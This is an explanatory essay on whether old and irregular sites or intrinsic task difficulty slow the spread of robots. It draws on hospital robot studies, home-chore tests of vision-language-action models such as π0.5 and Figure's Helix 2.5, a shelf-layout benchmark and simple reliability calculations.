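# Old and irregular environments as a barrier to physical automation

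## What does it mean to say that old and irregular places hold back robots?

Physical automation is the use of machines, especially robots, for work that people otherwise do with their hands and bodies. It has spread unevenly. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, while people still do nearly all plumbing. One explanation is that the places hold robots back, because much physical work happens in buildings, plants and networks that were built before anyone thought of using robots in them, and no two are quite alike. The rival explanation is that the work itself is still too hard for robots and would be just as hard in a tidy new building.

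*Service Robots for Hospitals* (Özkil, Fan and colleagues, 2009) traced the flow of goods through Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, which dates from 1913 and consists of separate buildings, most of them connected by tunnels. Every day staff sent out 30 to 45 carts of clean linen, and one employee went round 60 storerooms to estimate what each needed. Moving a cart from a laundry to a storeroom is simple physical work, and robots already do it elsewhere. In 2016, according to KFF Health News' *R2D2's Next Assignment*, a team of 27 robots was hauling linen, meals and waste around a new University of California hospital in San Francisco. Government Technology reported that the lifts and doors there were designed to open for the robots. Doors built in 1913 were not designed to open on a wireless signal, so in a building of that age either the robot has to work the handle or someone has to alter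 the door.

Some jobs are hard to automate even in a new car plant, where everything stands where the engineers put it. One is installing the wire harness, the bundle of flexible cables that carries power and signals through the car. Kienle, Alt and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* that workers still do most of this job by hand, even though car makers use robots widely. The job is hard for a robot because a cable changes shape whenever something touches it, and the plug at its end has to meet its socket almost exactly.

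### Task difficulty, irregularity and age

*Task difficulty* is how hard a job is for a robot in a familiar, well-arranged place. It is high for the harness and low for the linen. *Irregularity* is variation, between sites or within one site over time, that stops one solution from working everywhere. An *existing site* (planners say "brownfield") is a building, plant or network already in use that robots must fit into. A *new site* ("greenfield") is a facility that its owners build from scratch and can design around robots. A *legacy object* is a building, machine or network that was built before anyone considered robots and is still in use.

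People who say that old places hold robots back often treat differences between sites, disorder within a site, and age as one problem. These have different causes and, more importantly, different solutions.

A robot that moves from one building to another has to cope with the differences between them. In *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025) sent a robot with an arm on errands through a care home and a university office building, where it had to open closed doors and press lift buttons made for people. It completed 88.6% of 79 tasks in the care home and 80.0% of 40 in the offices. With so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers found a physical reason for it. The office building has long, bare corridors with few features that a robot can use to work out its position, while the care home has short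 halls and plenty of corners. This explanation does not involve the buildings' age, and the robot did better in the building laid out more like a home.

Disorder within a site comes from what people do there from hour to hour. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports observations of robots pulling carts of cutlery through the basement of a Danish hospital. The hospital had painted lanes for the robots at the junctions, but they strayed from the lanes to avoid porters' trucks, cyclists and boxes that staff had left on the floor. When they could not get round a box, they stopped and waited until it was gone. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The building's narrow corridors made these problems worse, but a new basement would have boxes and porters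 too.

Age causes further problems. Drawings of the building are missing or predate several alterations. Parts have worn, so a latch sticks unless someone lifts the handle first. The interfaces that let one machine send a signal to another are obsolete or were never installed. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, which reports a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, gives a small example of an interface problem. The robot's route from intensive care to the laboratory went through two semi-automated doors that open only on a trigger, in one case a radio tag. Even a fairly new door can cause this problem if it was installed before anyone planned to send a robot through it.

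Age and irregularity don't always occur together. A building site is new but irregular, because its layout changes every week. A row of fifty identical weaving machines from the 1970s is old but regular, and an engineer who works out how to automate one has more or less worked out how to automate them all, at least until wear makes them differ. If age were the real obstacle, the building site should be easier to automate than the weaving shed.

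Whether a robot is held back by a hard task or an awkward place depends on how the job is defined. Carrying linen includes opening doors in an old hospital, but not in one with automatic doors. Working a door handle is hard for a robot arm. Schulze and colleagues report that their robot cannot manage doors that close by themselves, because its single arm has to let go of one handle and reach round to the other while nothing holds the door. The sensible rule is to define the job by its result, such as clean linen in the storeroom, and to count any extra work a particular building adds as irregularity. If a study defines its tasks more finely, more of the same trouble will count as task difficulty.

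### Why a programmed robot needs a fixed place

A conventional industrial robot is an arm that repeats recorded movements. An engineer records a series of positions, and the arm runs through them thousands of times, returning to almost exactly the same points. In the simplest case, the program contains only these positions and no information about the part, so if the part is two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. Factories therefore use clamps, jigs and conveyors to make sure each part is in the right place. The roboticist Ayonga Hereid explains in Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* that the strict order of an assembly line or warehouse lets engineers program the movements in advance, or mark objects and destinations with simple printed codes.

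Cameras reduce this dependence, but less than one might expect. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) first built a conventional robot, with good modern vision software, to plug cable connectors into a standard test board. The robot located the board from printed markers, matched the camera image to a design drawing of the connector, estimated the connector's position and angle, and planned a path. If the first push failed, it felt for the socket in a spiral. These steps worked only if the markers were present, the drawing existed, the light was right, and the connector already hung within five centimetres of its socket. Even switching to a similar connector with a different number of contacts required lengthy recalibration and reprogramming. An old building with no drawings and forty kinds of socket would fail to meet nearly all of these requirements.

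A *vision-language-action model*, by contrast, is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the towels on the shelf", into robot movements. Engineers train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering by remote control. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the recorded movements. When the robot is working, the network takes in new images several times a second and outputs the next short stretch of motion. The network determines the shelf's position from the current images instead of using a stored position, so the robot's movement changes if the shelf moves.

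In principle, then, a robot no longer needs a fixed environment. It depends instead on its training data, so the question becomes one of *transfer*, the robot's ability to do a trained task with objects or in places absent from its training. Some tasks also remain difficult for a trained robot, for reasons unrelated to old buildings. The second robot that He and colleagues built learned each phase of a cable-cleaning job from about 100 demonstrations (it took no verbal instructions, so it is a simpler relative of a vision-language-action model). Its best version was tested on a familiar board with every neighbouring socket empty. Its *success rate*, the share of attempts in which a robot completes the task as the test defines it, was 76% for pulling the plug out and putting it back.

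### Where the idea comes from

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known attempt to list what resists automation, groups awkward workplaces with dexterity. Frey and Osborne estimated how likely computers and robots were to take over each of 702 American occupations, and named three "bottlenecks": creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. For perception and manipulation, they used three measures from a US Department of Labor occupational database: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often a job requires working in a "cramped work space" and awkward positions. They treated the third as a measure of how often the work is unstructured.

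Their argument for including places is close to the modern one. They wrote that homes are full of irregular objects and cluttered corners that stop anything on wheels, whereas supermarkets, factories, warehouses and hospitals have room for large wheeled things and are easier for robots to move around in. On building sites, work has to adapt to an irregular layout and to the weather. Prefabrication avoids this by moving part of the construction into a factory, where conditions are stable.

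The measure is weak evidence about old places, though, because it captures how cramped a workspace is, not how irregular or old. The inside of an aircraft wing is cramped but identical in every aircraft of the type, while a rambling old house may have plenty of space but no two doors alike. The estimates also start from judgements. The authors and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended the pattern to the rest. The model gives one probability per occupation, without separating the effect of the dexterity a job requires from that of the space it is done in.

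David Autor, an economist at MIT, described the mechanism in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). When engineers cannot make a machine adaptable enough for its surroundings, they can simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine can work in them. Autor called this "environmental control". In one of his examples, robots fit windscreens to new cars on the assembly line, but a technician comes out to replace a broken one. The example is good but not pure, because the technician works in a less predictable place and also has to remove the broken glass and prepare the frame. The other approach Autor described is machine learning, in which the machine infers from data the rules that nobody can write down. Roughly, the first approach leads to the programmed arm and the second to the vision-language-action model.

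Environmental control explains why existing sites should matter. The owner of a new site can design the surroundings for robots. At an existing site, somebody has to *retrofit*, that is, alter the site or machine so that robots can work there, and do it again at the next site if that site is different. Retrofitting is a large part of the *integration cost*, which covers everything spent on making a robot work at a site beyond the price of the robot. Özkil and colleagues described three options for Bispebjerg hospital: fit robots into the existing routines, redesign some routines around robots, or restructure the whole transport system around a central store. Most hospital robots at the time were used in the first way, which Özkil and colleagues considered the easiest but thought left much of the benefit unused.

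### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that old and irregular places hold back robots comes in two strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that existing sites add years between when robots can do a job in a well-arranged place and when they do it in most of the places where the job exists. The strong form is that existing sites delay robots more than task difficulty does. On this view, making every site new and orderly overnight, while tasks stayed as hard as they are, would speed the spread of robots more than making every task easy and leaving the sites as they are.

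If the strong claim is true, a new hospital or factory should need few people for physical work, while an older one doing the same work in the same year needs many. The weak claim predicts only that robots arrive at the new site first, so it is compatible with a new car plant where many people still fit wiring harnesses. If new and existing sites employ about the same number of people for the same jobs, that is evidence against both claims.

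Tasks that machines can already do test the two claims more cleanly, because the difficulty of the task is mostly no longer a factor. Both claims predict that existing sites will still lag behind, but the strong one also requires the lag to last longer than engineers took to solve the task. For example, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robots give healthcare workers more time to focus on patient care* (2021) describes hospital robots that carry linen and medication, some of which operate lifts and doors. Yet according to Fraunhofer IPA's *A new robot for the healthcare sector transports items to patients’ rooms*, the driverless vehicles in use at many large hospitals can run only in separate supply wings, and the larger robots that move among people often have trouble in narrow corridors. This fits the weak claim, but it does not show how many years the lag lasts, and price or hostile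 porters could account for part of it.

If the strong claim is right, a robot should do well in the building where it trained and much worse in one it has never seen, with success rates of, say, 95% and 40%. If task difficulty dominates, it should do badly in both, say 50% and 45%. Tests of this kind mean little unless they separately count *remote assistance*, which is help from a person at a distance who takes over or advises when the robot cannot proceed. An unfamiliar kitchen is also not necessarily an old one. Still, how long the barrier could last depends most on transfer, the ability to work in places where the robot did not train. Without transfer, robots could not enter old buildings as they stand, and the delay would end only as fast as owners retrofit them or as *stock turnover*, the rate at which owners replace buildings and equipment, allows.

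The two causes can also interact. The cable board that He and colleagues built gets harder as more cables fill the neighbouring sockets, and they left those sockets empty because their two-fingered gripper could not work cleanly among other cables. Crowding is a feature of the place, but it would matter less if the robot had the dexterity the task already demands. Frey and Osborne allowed for a similar interaction in their model, in which one characteristic of a job may have no effect until another is high enough.

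This makes it hard to divide the delay between the two causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots will need 20 years to take over some job, but would need only 6 if the sites were orderly, or 8 if the task were easy instead. Removing the irregularity would save 14 years and removing the difficulty would save 12, for a total of 26, which is more than the whole delay. The total can also be too small. If owners alter their buildings while engineers are still working on the task, and each effort takes ten years, removing either barrier alone saves nothing. The strong claim can still be true or false in these cases, since it only compares the two savings. But it may be impossible to say what share of the delay each barrier causes, such as 60% for old buildings and 40% for hard tasks.

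## How well do robots work in places they have never seen?

Comparing a robot's success rate in rooms where it has trained with its rate in unfamiliar rooms shows how much unfamiliarity lowers its performance. Most published tests report only one of these rates, usually the one for unfamiliar rooms, so it is hard to tell whether the room or the task caused the failures.

### The same homes, with and without training there

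*π0.5* (2025), a report by the robotics company Physical Intelligence on its vision-language-action model of the same name, comes closest to a clean comparison. The company had wheeled robots with arms put dishes in the sink, make beds and clear bedroom floors in homes that were not in the training data. The model first produces the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then converts that step into one second of joint movements.

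The researchers trained several versions of the model on different numbers of homes. They trained another version on the same additional data plus recordings from the test homes. Performance in the test homes rose steadily with the number of training homes, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of the version trained on recordings from the test homes.

This design isolates the effect of unfamiliarity because nearly everything else stays the same. Both versions do the same chores in the same rooms and are scored the same way, so a cramped kitchen or a slippery plate can't explain a difference in their results. But only one version had recordings of those rooms to learn from. Since the other version nearly matched it, most of the failures that remained in the test homes would probably have happened even after training there. This is roughly what one would expect if hard tasks hold robots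 back more than unfamiliar places do.

This result has limits. Physical Intelligence wanted to test new settings, not new skills, so the chores need little dexterity. The home-trained version is also not the best possible for those homes, because it is a general model with some local recordings mixed in. Engineers who spent months on a single kitchen might get much further, which would reopen the performance gap. And besides data from the 100 homes, the model learned from recordings of stationary robot arms in many other homes, data from other types of robots, and images and text from the web.

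The complete model scored 83% on full cleaning tasks, but this is an average over parts of the job, such as the share of objects that end up in the right place. Someone who wants an empty sink will care more about how often the robot finishes the whole job. If a job has four parts and each succeeds 83% of the time, independently of the others, the robot finishes the whole job only 47% of the time.

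### Thirty rented homes

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, used the stricter kind of scoring in a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores there "without any new training". Park (2026) describes the test method in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the company's write-up.

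Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It obtained toys, towels and bedding for the test separately, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores. The robots worked with whatever sofas, beds and tables each home had. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over floors and furniture, dropped the towels haphazardly and rumpled the bedclothes. Figure also did not alter the homes for the test, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

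Figure had already adapted the model to each of the three chores with recordings from other places, and it used one fixed version per chore in all 30 homes. The test therefore measures transfer to new rooms and objects, for tasks that the robot has trained on. Figure ran every chore 140 times with Helix 2.5 and 140 times with a version that lacked the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities.

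| Chore | What counts as success | Without the human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
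| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the 8% as 9%.) There was no partial credit. An attempt also failed if the robot took longer than a minute per toy or three minutes per towel, or if a person had to step in for safety, which many demonstrations don't disclose.

The toys probably look like the hardest chore because there are so many of them. If each toy succeeds or fails independently, a 40% chance of collecting about 14 in a row means the robot collects any one toy about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for a single towel. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a robot that can't reach behind one sofa may miss three toys there, so these figures are rough. Still, picking up one toy in an unfamiliar living room seems close to routine, and the robots seem to lack the consistency to do it 14 times without a mistake.

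It is harder to say whether the remaining failures come from the homes or from the chores. The right comparison would be with Helix 2.5 after training in those same 30 homes. The closest available comparison is with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which was trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that Helix 2.5 reached a success rate comparable to Helix 02's in homes it had no data from, using half as much task data.

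Helix 2.5 did about as well in unfamiliar homes as the older model did in a place where it had been trained. Because Helix 2.5 is also the better model, the comparison can't show whether unfamiliarity is the main problem. It also leaves open how much Helix 2.5 would gain from training on site. If its success rate in familiar homes were 60%, nearly all of its failures in unfamiliar homes would come from the difficulty of the chores, whereas at 95%, nearly all would come from the unfamiliarity of the homes.

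极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from another Chinese technology outlet, reports the objections of two critics who drew firmer conclusions about Figure. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded a company that makes motion controllers for robots, argued that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so the 44% of attempts that failed prove that Figure's method does not generalise. Ensslen confuses generalisation with reliability. A robot that fails 44% of the time in every home, including the one it trained in, generalises perfectly well but is unreliable. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival firm Sunday Robotics, was more accurate in writing that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability.

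Zhao's company has published a much higher success rate for folding clothes, 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). 极客公园 points out that each of those attempts was a single garment, while each of Figure's was four towels in a row. At 99.1% per garment, the success rate for four in a row would be about 96%, still far above Figure's 62%. But the garments, robots, places and rules also differed, and the two numbers aren't enough to tell which of these caused the gap.

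Figure has also stressed that its robots succeeded at least once in every one of the 30 homes, 爱范儿 reports. Success rates could still have varied widely between homes. If the attempts were split evenly, each home had 14, and a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time in an awkward home has a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 tries. The homes may also have been easier than average, since the writer at 极客公园 thought they looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

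Some separate evidence suggests that folding cloth is hard for today's robots wherever they are. In *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 report on a later model, Ai, Amin and colleagues asked ten operators to fold shirts by steering a two-armed industrial robot. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice steering robots, but had never folded shirts with this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model, which also had no laundry recordings from that robot, succeeded 80% of the time. The operators know what a folded shirt looks like and aren't confused by a new room, so most of their failures must have come from the arms, the grippers, the controls and their lack of practice with that machine.

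### What makes a robot cope with new rooms

In both companies' experiments, robots coped better with new places after more varied training. Physical Intelligence tested this by leaving out parts of π0.5's training data. Without the recordings of stationary robots in many other homes, the model's score on cleaning tasks fell from 83% to 57%. Its score also fell, from 94% to 31%, on a test in which the robot had to move particular objects into a drawer, including some kinds absent from its robot data. Leaving out the web images and text barely affected the cleaning score, at 82%, but cut the drawer score to 74%. The web data seems to have mainly helped the model recognise unfamiliar objects, while the skill of handling them in different rooms seems to have come from the other robots' data.

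Leaving out a set of recordings reduces both the amount of data and its variety, and either could explain the drop. Ai and colleagues separated the two effects for the later model. They trained one version without the fifth of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. On short tasks that were new to the robot, the version without the most varied data did much worse, although both had learned from the same amount. The experiment varied tasks, not rooms, so it supports the point about homes only by analogy.

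Figure's comparison of 8% with 56% is harder to interpret. Both versions had the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but only one was also trained on Index, Figure's large collection of human behaviour. Each chore makes up at most 1.9% of Index. Figure takes the gain as evidence that experience from people transfers to robots in new homes, but Index may instead have made the robot better at handling things anywhere. The version without Index had no training before the chore recordings, so it might well have struggled even in a home it knew. Testing both versions in a familiar home would distinguish between these explanations.

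Figure also trained models on four sets of Index data, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement, and the pattern was regular enough that the company could forecast the result for the largest set from the three smaller ones. More data will therefore probably reduce prediction error further, but these results don't show how far it must fall to raise the success rate from 56% to 95%. 极客公园 notes that a success rate stuck near one half would prove the critics right.

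If variety in the training data is what makes the difference, a company that records 100 more homes improves every robot that runs its model, while an owner who retrofits a building solves the problem only for that building. Unfamiliar rooms would then stop being a barrier in all ordinary homes at about the same time, with no need to rebuild any of them. But the data has to cover the kinds of places where the robots will work. 爱范儿 reports that contributors in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos to Index by its launch, but people who film themselves doing chores will show many more kitchens than boiler rooms.

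### Strange instructions and strange appliances

In the tests so far, the chores were familiar and only the surroundings were new. A robot in somebody's home will also get requests it was not trained for. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training. Each scenario was a sequence of three to six instructions that involved tidying items, using furniture or wiping up spills. π0.7 correctly followed a clearly larger share of all the instructions than either π0.5 or the version in between.

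Unlike the older models, the newer one can take a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, along with the instruction. A second model generates this picture from the current camera view. The picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which an instruction like "Open the fridge door" does not specify. This could be useful in a building full of odd fittings, since the image model has learned from pictures of far more handles than any robot has touched.

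This test didn't include familiar homes, so it can't be used to estimate how much performance drops in unfamiliar kitchens. But the newer model performs better than the older one in the same kitchens, even though the homes haven't changed.

The air fryer experiment shows the limits more clearly. None of the company's robot recordings showed anyone cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, though similar appliances did appear in videos of people and in outside data. Ai and colleagues write that just asking the robot to do such a task would not work, because it has several stages and can take up to five minutes. When a person coached the robot one step at a time ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"), π0.7 did far better than the earlier models, which generally could not follow the coaching. The researchers then used records of these sessions to train the part of the system that chooses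 the next step. After this training, the robot did the task without a coach roughly as well as it had with one, and nobody had needed to steer its arms by remote control to teach it the task.

The robot mainly lacked the order of the steps, since it could already pull a handle and pick up a vegetable. This report counts coaching as remote assistance, even if the coach is standing in the same kitchen, so the coached result does not mean that the robot could use an air fryer unaided. The uncoached result came only after lessons on that task. But teaching a robot to use an unfamiliar machine through words takes less effort than collecting new robot recordings, and a caretaker could presumably do it. The method assumes that the appliance works as it should, so it may not work for worn, damaged or one-off objects.

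### How much one layout differs from the next

An average over 30 homes does not show how much the homes differ. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences on a much smaller scale, using an IKEA KALLAX shelf with three by four compartments. A program picks six compartments at random to leave empty and fills the others with doors and drawers from a pool of up to 82 inserts. Any laboratory can rebuild a layout from its code number.

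Two robots, one in Bonn and one in Zurich, had to open the doors and drawers by at least ten centimetres. They were Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, and Hello Robot's Stretch 3, a mobile robot. Over 568 attempts, Spot's average success rate was 71% on doors and 88% on drawers, while Stretch's was 18% and 64%. The results varied widely with the choice of layouts. Spot's success rate on doors was 67% on one randomly chosen group of layouts and 100% on another, and on drawers it ranged from 65% to 100%. Stretch's success rate on drawers reached 71% on its best group, so a test that used only that group for Stretch and only Spot's worst group for Spot would have made Stretch look like the better robot.

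To separate the effect of the layout from luck, Gläßer and colleagues write the variance of a robot's score on one layout as

σ² + B/J

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate from layout to layout, J is the number of attempts at each door or drawer, and B measures the chance variation between attempts on the same layout. If the robot attempts every door a hundred times, the second part nearly vanishes, but the first stays the same. The variance of the average over K layouts is this sum divided by K. Only more layouts can bring down the part that comes from σ².

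The size of each part follows from another of their results. They calculated the smallest difference between the two robots that their data could reliably reveal, first with separate layouts for each robot and then with half of the layouts shared. Sharing half of the layouts halves the between-layout part of the variance and leaves the within-layout part unchanged. For doors, it cut the smallest detectable difference from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points. That is a 41% cut in variance, so the between-layout part must be about 82% of the total, and the within-layout part about 18%. The same calculation for drawers gives about 76% and 24%.

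These shares describe a layout's average score over several doors and attempts. The outcome of a single attempt depends much more on chance. If the two robots were equally sensitive to layout, the typical spread of true success rates between layouts would be about 22 percentage points for doors and 15 for drawers. All these figures come from six to eight layouts per robot and task, and a spread estimated from six could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

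Still, even new furniture from one manufacturer can produce such differences, though a KALLAX shelf is neither old nor irregular compared with a Victorian terrace. Some of the apparent differences between places are differences between tasks, since Gläßer and colleagues note that a recessed bottom drawer is harder than an open shelf at chest height. As with the hospital doors, whether a difference counts as one of place or of task depends on how finely one defines the job.

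The difference between the robots was larger than the typical difference between layouts. On doors, Spot was ahead by 53 points, although both robots ran broadly similar software. A shelf that is nearly impossible for one robot is therefore fairly easy for another, which suggests that better robots would overcome much of the difficulty that layouts cause. Both robots used separate programs for finding handles, navigating and grasping. The results of a single network trained on thousands of handles might vary either less or more from shelf to shelf.

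The formula also gives an estimate of the uncertainty in the home tests. If homes differ from each other as much as these shelves did for doors, an average over six rooms, as in the π0.7 test, has a standard error of about nine percentage points from the choice of rooms alone. For Figure's 30 homes, the standard error is about four points. A difference of five or ten points between two models tested in different homes would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

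Disorder in the starting position can matter as much as layout. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions a Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes. The robot succeeded 70% of the time in an "easy" version of the task and 40% of the time in a "messy" one, even though the engineers had recorded more demonstrations for the messy version (3,000, compared with 2,000 for the easy one).

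### Why transfer can still be the main bottleneck

The results from π0.5 suggest that a robot loses little performance in a home it has never seen. But in a March 2026 survey of 14 tasks, Epoch AI calls transfer "the bottleneck that separates demos from deployment". The survey rated each task on a five-step scale from early research to production, based mostly on companies' demonstrations and deployments, but also on research papers and some interviews.

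Robots had reached production in only two of the 14 tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things under water. Delivering food and carrying people around large buildings were at the pilot stage. Robots could sort parcels, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom in laboratories. The other seven tasks were less advanced. In some, such as cleaning a kitchen and connecting the cables inside a computer, robots had shown only parts of the job or had severe limits. In others, such as cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture, they could do hardly any of the job.

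Part of the disagreement is over what counts as transfer. Epoch AI includes new objects and new tasks as well as new places. It suggests that a robot may find a new kitchen easier than a familiar one in an unfamiliar state, with a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto the plates. The π0.5 comparison only concerns the effect of a new home, so a robot could work well in an unfamiliar kitchen and still be unable to load the dishwasher.

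The survey also starts from demonstrations, which affects what looks like the bottleneck. A company that shows a robot turning a key has already overcome most of the difficulty of the task for that key, so the remaining obstacle to a useful product is handling other keys and doors. The comparison leaves out tasks that are too hard for anyone to demonstrate. According to the survey, no robot had cooked pasta from start to finish or used tools to assemble furniture, even in a familiar place, so the first bottleneck for those tasks is the task itself. Even for tasks that companies do demonstrate, success in familiar places can be modest. In a set of demonstrations by Physical Intelligence that included the key, success averaged about 52%, mostly after several hours of recordings for each task.

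Robots can carry most of their skill into a new home for laundry and tidying, the two household tasks in which Epoch AI found real evidence of transfer. Nobody had yet shown this for most other manipulation tasks, and the survey advises against assuming it. In March, the survey reported that Figure's robot had tidied a living area in what looked like a controlled setting, with no sign of transfer to other places. Six months later, Figure had results from 30 homes, which narrowed this gap in the evidence. Those results covered much the same kinds of chore, so they provide little evidence about tasks involving dishwashers or cables.

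The building also hardly matters when a robot folds laundry. Epoch AI describes a robot from Dyna Robotics that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% passing a quality check. The company has also shown its robots folding in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. A robot folding at a table needs little else from the building, and towels are much the same in old and new buildings. This success is therefore not evidence that a robot could fix the pipes in those buildings.

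The navigation tasks in the survey suggest that a robot's success depends on the combination of place and task. Robots inspect pipes under water and driverless lorries haul ore in remote mines, so irregularity alone does not keep robots out. Epoch AI attributes this success to the task's tolerance for error, since a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Robots can also do precise tasks if the place is regular. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoid robots plugging flexible cables into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99% at human speed, whereas no robot had attempted the full job inside a cramped computer case.

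Irregularity seems to hinder robots most when the task leaves little room for error. An old building could therefore be easy for a robot that moves linen but hard for one that repairs taps.

### Old homes against new ones

None of these experiments compares old places with new ones, and a new flat can be as unfamiliar to a robot as a farmhouse from 1800. The robots in Figure's test handled toys and towels that the company had brought. They used the house's own beds and sofas, but they did not have to turn its keys, free its sticking drawers or reach into its fuse box. If age makes a home harder for robots, it is probably because of things like these.

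To settle whether old buildings are harder for robots, researchers could run the same robot on the same chores in pairs of homes, one old and one recent, matched for size and clutter. Some of the chores should involve the house itself, such as opening windows or changing a tap washer. Researchers should also test each robot in a few homes where it has trained, to show how often it fails for reasons unrelated to the place. No such test seems to have been published for homes or workplaces.

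Simulation would be an inexpensive way to test robots in unfamiliar kitchens, because a programmer could vary the kitchens while holding the tasks fixed. Gläßer and colleagues list several benchmarks that simulate household activities on a large scale, including RoboCasa and BEHAVIOR-1K. But they also point out that simulators cannot fully reproduce the physics of contact or camera errors. A worn door differs from a new one in these respects, so a simulated old kitchen would probably reproduce the look of old cupboards but not the faults in their hinges.

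A real experiment comparing old and new homes would not need to be enormous. If homes vary as much as the shelves in the shelf study did, and the robot makes 14 attempts in each, researchers would need roughly 20 old homes and 20 new ones, by the shelf study's formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. That is ten more homes than Figure rented. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 80 of each.

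## Why might one-off and antique objects stay hard after ordinary rooms are solved?

A robot that can tidy any ordinary living room will eventually encounter unusual objects, such as a 1930s fuse box or a boiler whose maker closed decades ago. These may stay hard mainly because they are rare, which leaves few examples to learn from. Age tends to make objects rare because most examples of an old model are scrapped and owners repair the survivors in different ways. Sash windows are also old, but Britain has millions of them, so a robotics company could easily find enough to learn from.

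### Few examples, hidden faults and no practice

Robots learn common objects from many examples. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, Børnich, who runs the home-robot company 1X, says a robot learning to pick up coffee cups well would ideally see every cup in the world in as many settings as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100 objects a robot handles is a cup and one in ten million is a particular model of valve. To collect 100 examples, roughly the number He and colleagues used for each phase of their cable job, a fleet of robots would have to handle about 10,000 objects for the cup and a billion for the valve. In practice, the valve is easier to learn than this suggests because it has a lot in common with other valves, and the robot needs examples of that model only for the features that nothing else has.

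A company could use a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate how often its robots will encounter a new kind of object. The chance that the next object is of a kind not in the company's recordings is roughly the share of recordings that show a kind seen exactly once. If 20,000 kinds appear exactly once in a million recordings, the next object has about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

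More recordings don't help if the camera can't see what matters. A seized bolt can look exactly like a free one. If one bolt in ten is seized and the robot turns them all equally hard, it will damage some of them however many bolts it has seen before. Buried pipes and undocumented wiring pose the same problem. Plumbers and electricians turn a bolt gently to feel whether it gives, or switch off a circuit to see which lights go out. A robot with force sensors could do much of this too, but every test takes time, and the robot has to recognize when one is needed.

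Engineers also can't practise on an irreplaceable object. They normally measure a robot's reliability by testing it repeatedly, but a medieval window allows only one attempt. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, they need 299 attempts in a row without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. They can practise on a replica, but they can only copy the faults they know about, so a replica of a corroded frame is not much use if nobody knows where the corrosion is.

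### How errors compound over a long job

Even if unfamiliar objects are uncommon, a long job gives a robot many chances to meet one. For example, if a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and any failure ruins the job, the robot finishes about 82% of its jobs (0.99²⁰).

Now suppose that one object in twenty is unfamiliar and the robot handles it correctly only 60% of the time. The average step succeeds with probability

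0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705

and the whole job with probability 0.9705²⁰, or about 55%. About 36% of jobs happen to include no unfamiliar object, and these still succeed 82% of the time. The rest succeed only 40% of the time. Unfamiliar objects turn up in a twentieth of the steps but cause about two-thirds of the failed ones.

| Illustrative assumption | Average step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
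| Every object familiar, 99% success | 99% | 82% |
| One object in 20 unfamiliar, 60% success | 97.05% | 55% |
| The same, but familiar objects never fail | 98% | 67% |
| The same as the 55% case, but 90% success on unfamiliar objects | 98.55% | 75% |
| The same as the 55% case, but one retry after any failure | 99.2% | 85% |
| One object in 200 unfamiliar, 60% success | 98.8% | 79% |

In the 67% case, perfecting the familiar steps removes less than half of the failures, so further progress has to come from handling unfamiliar objects better. Odd objects could therefore hold robots back even after ordinary rooms are solved.

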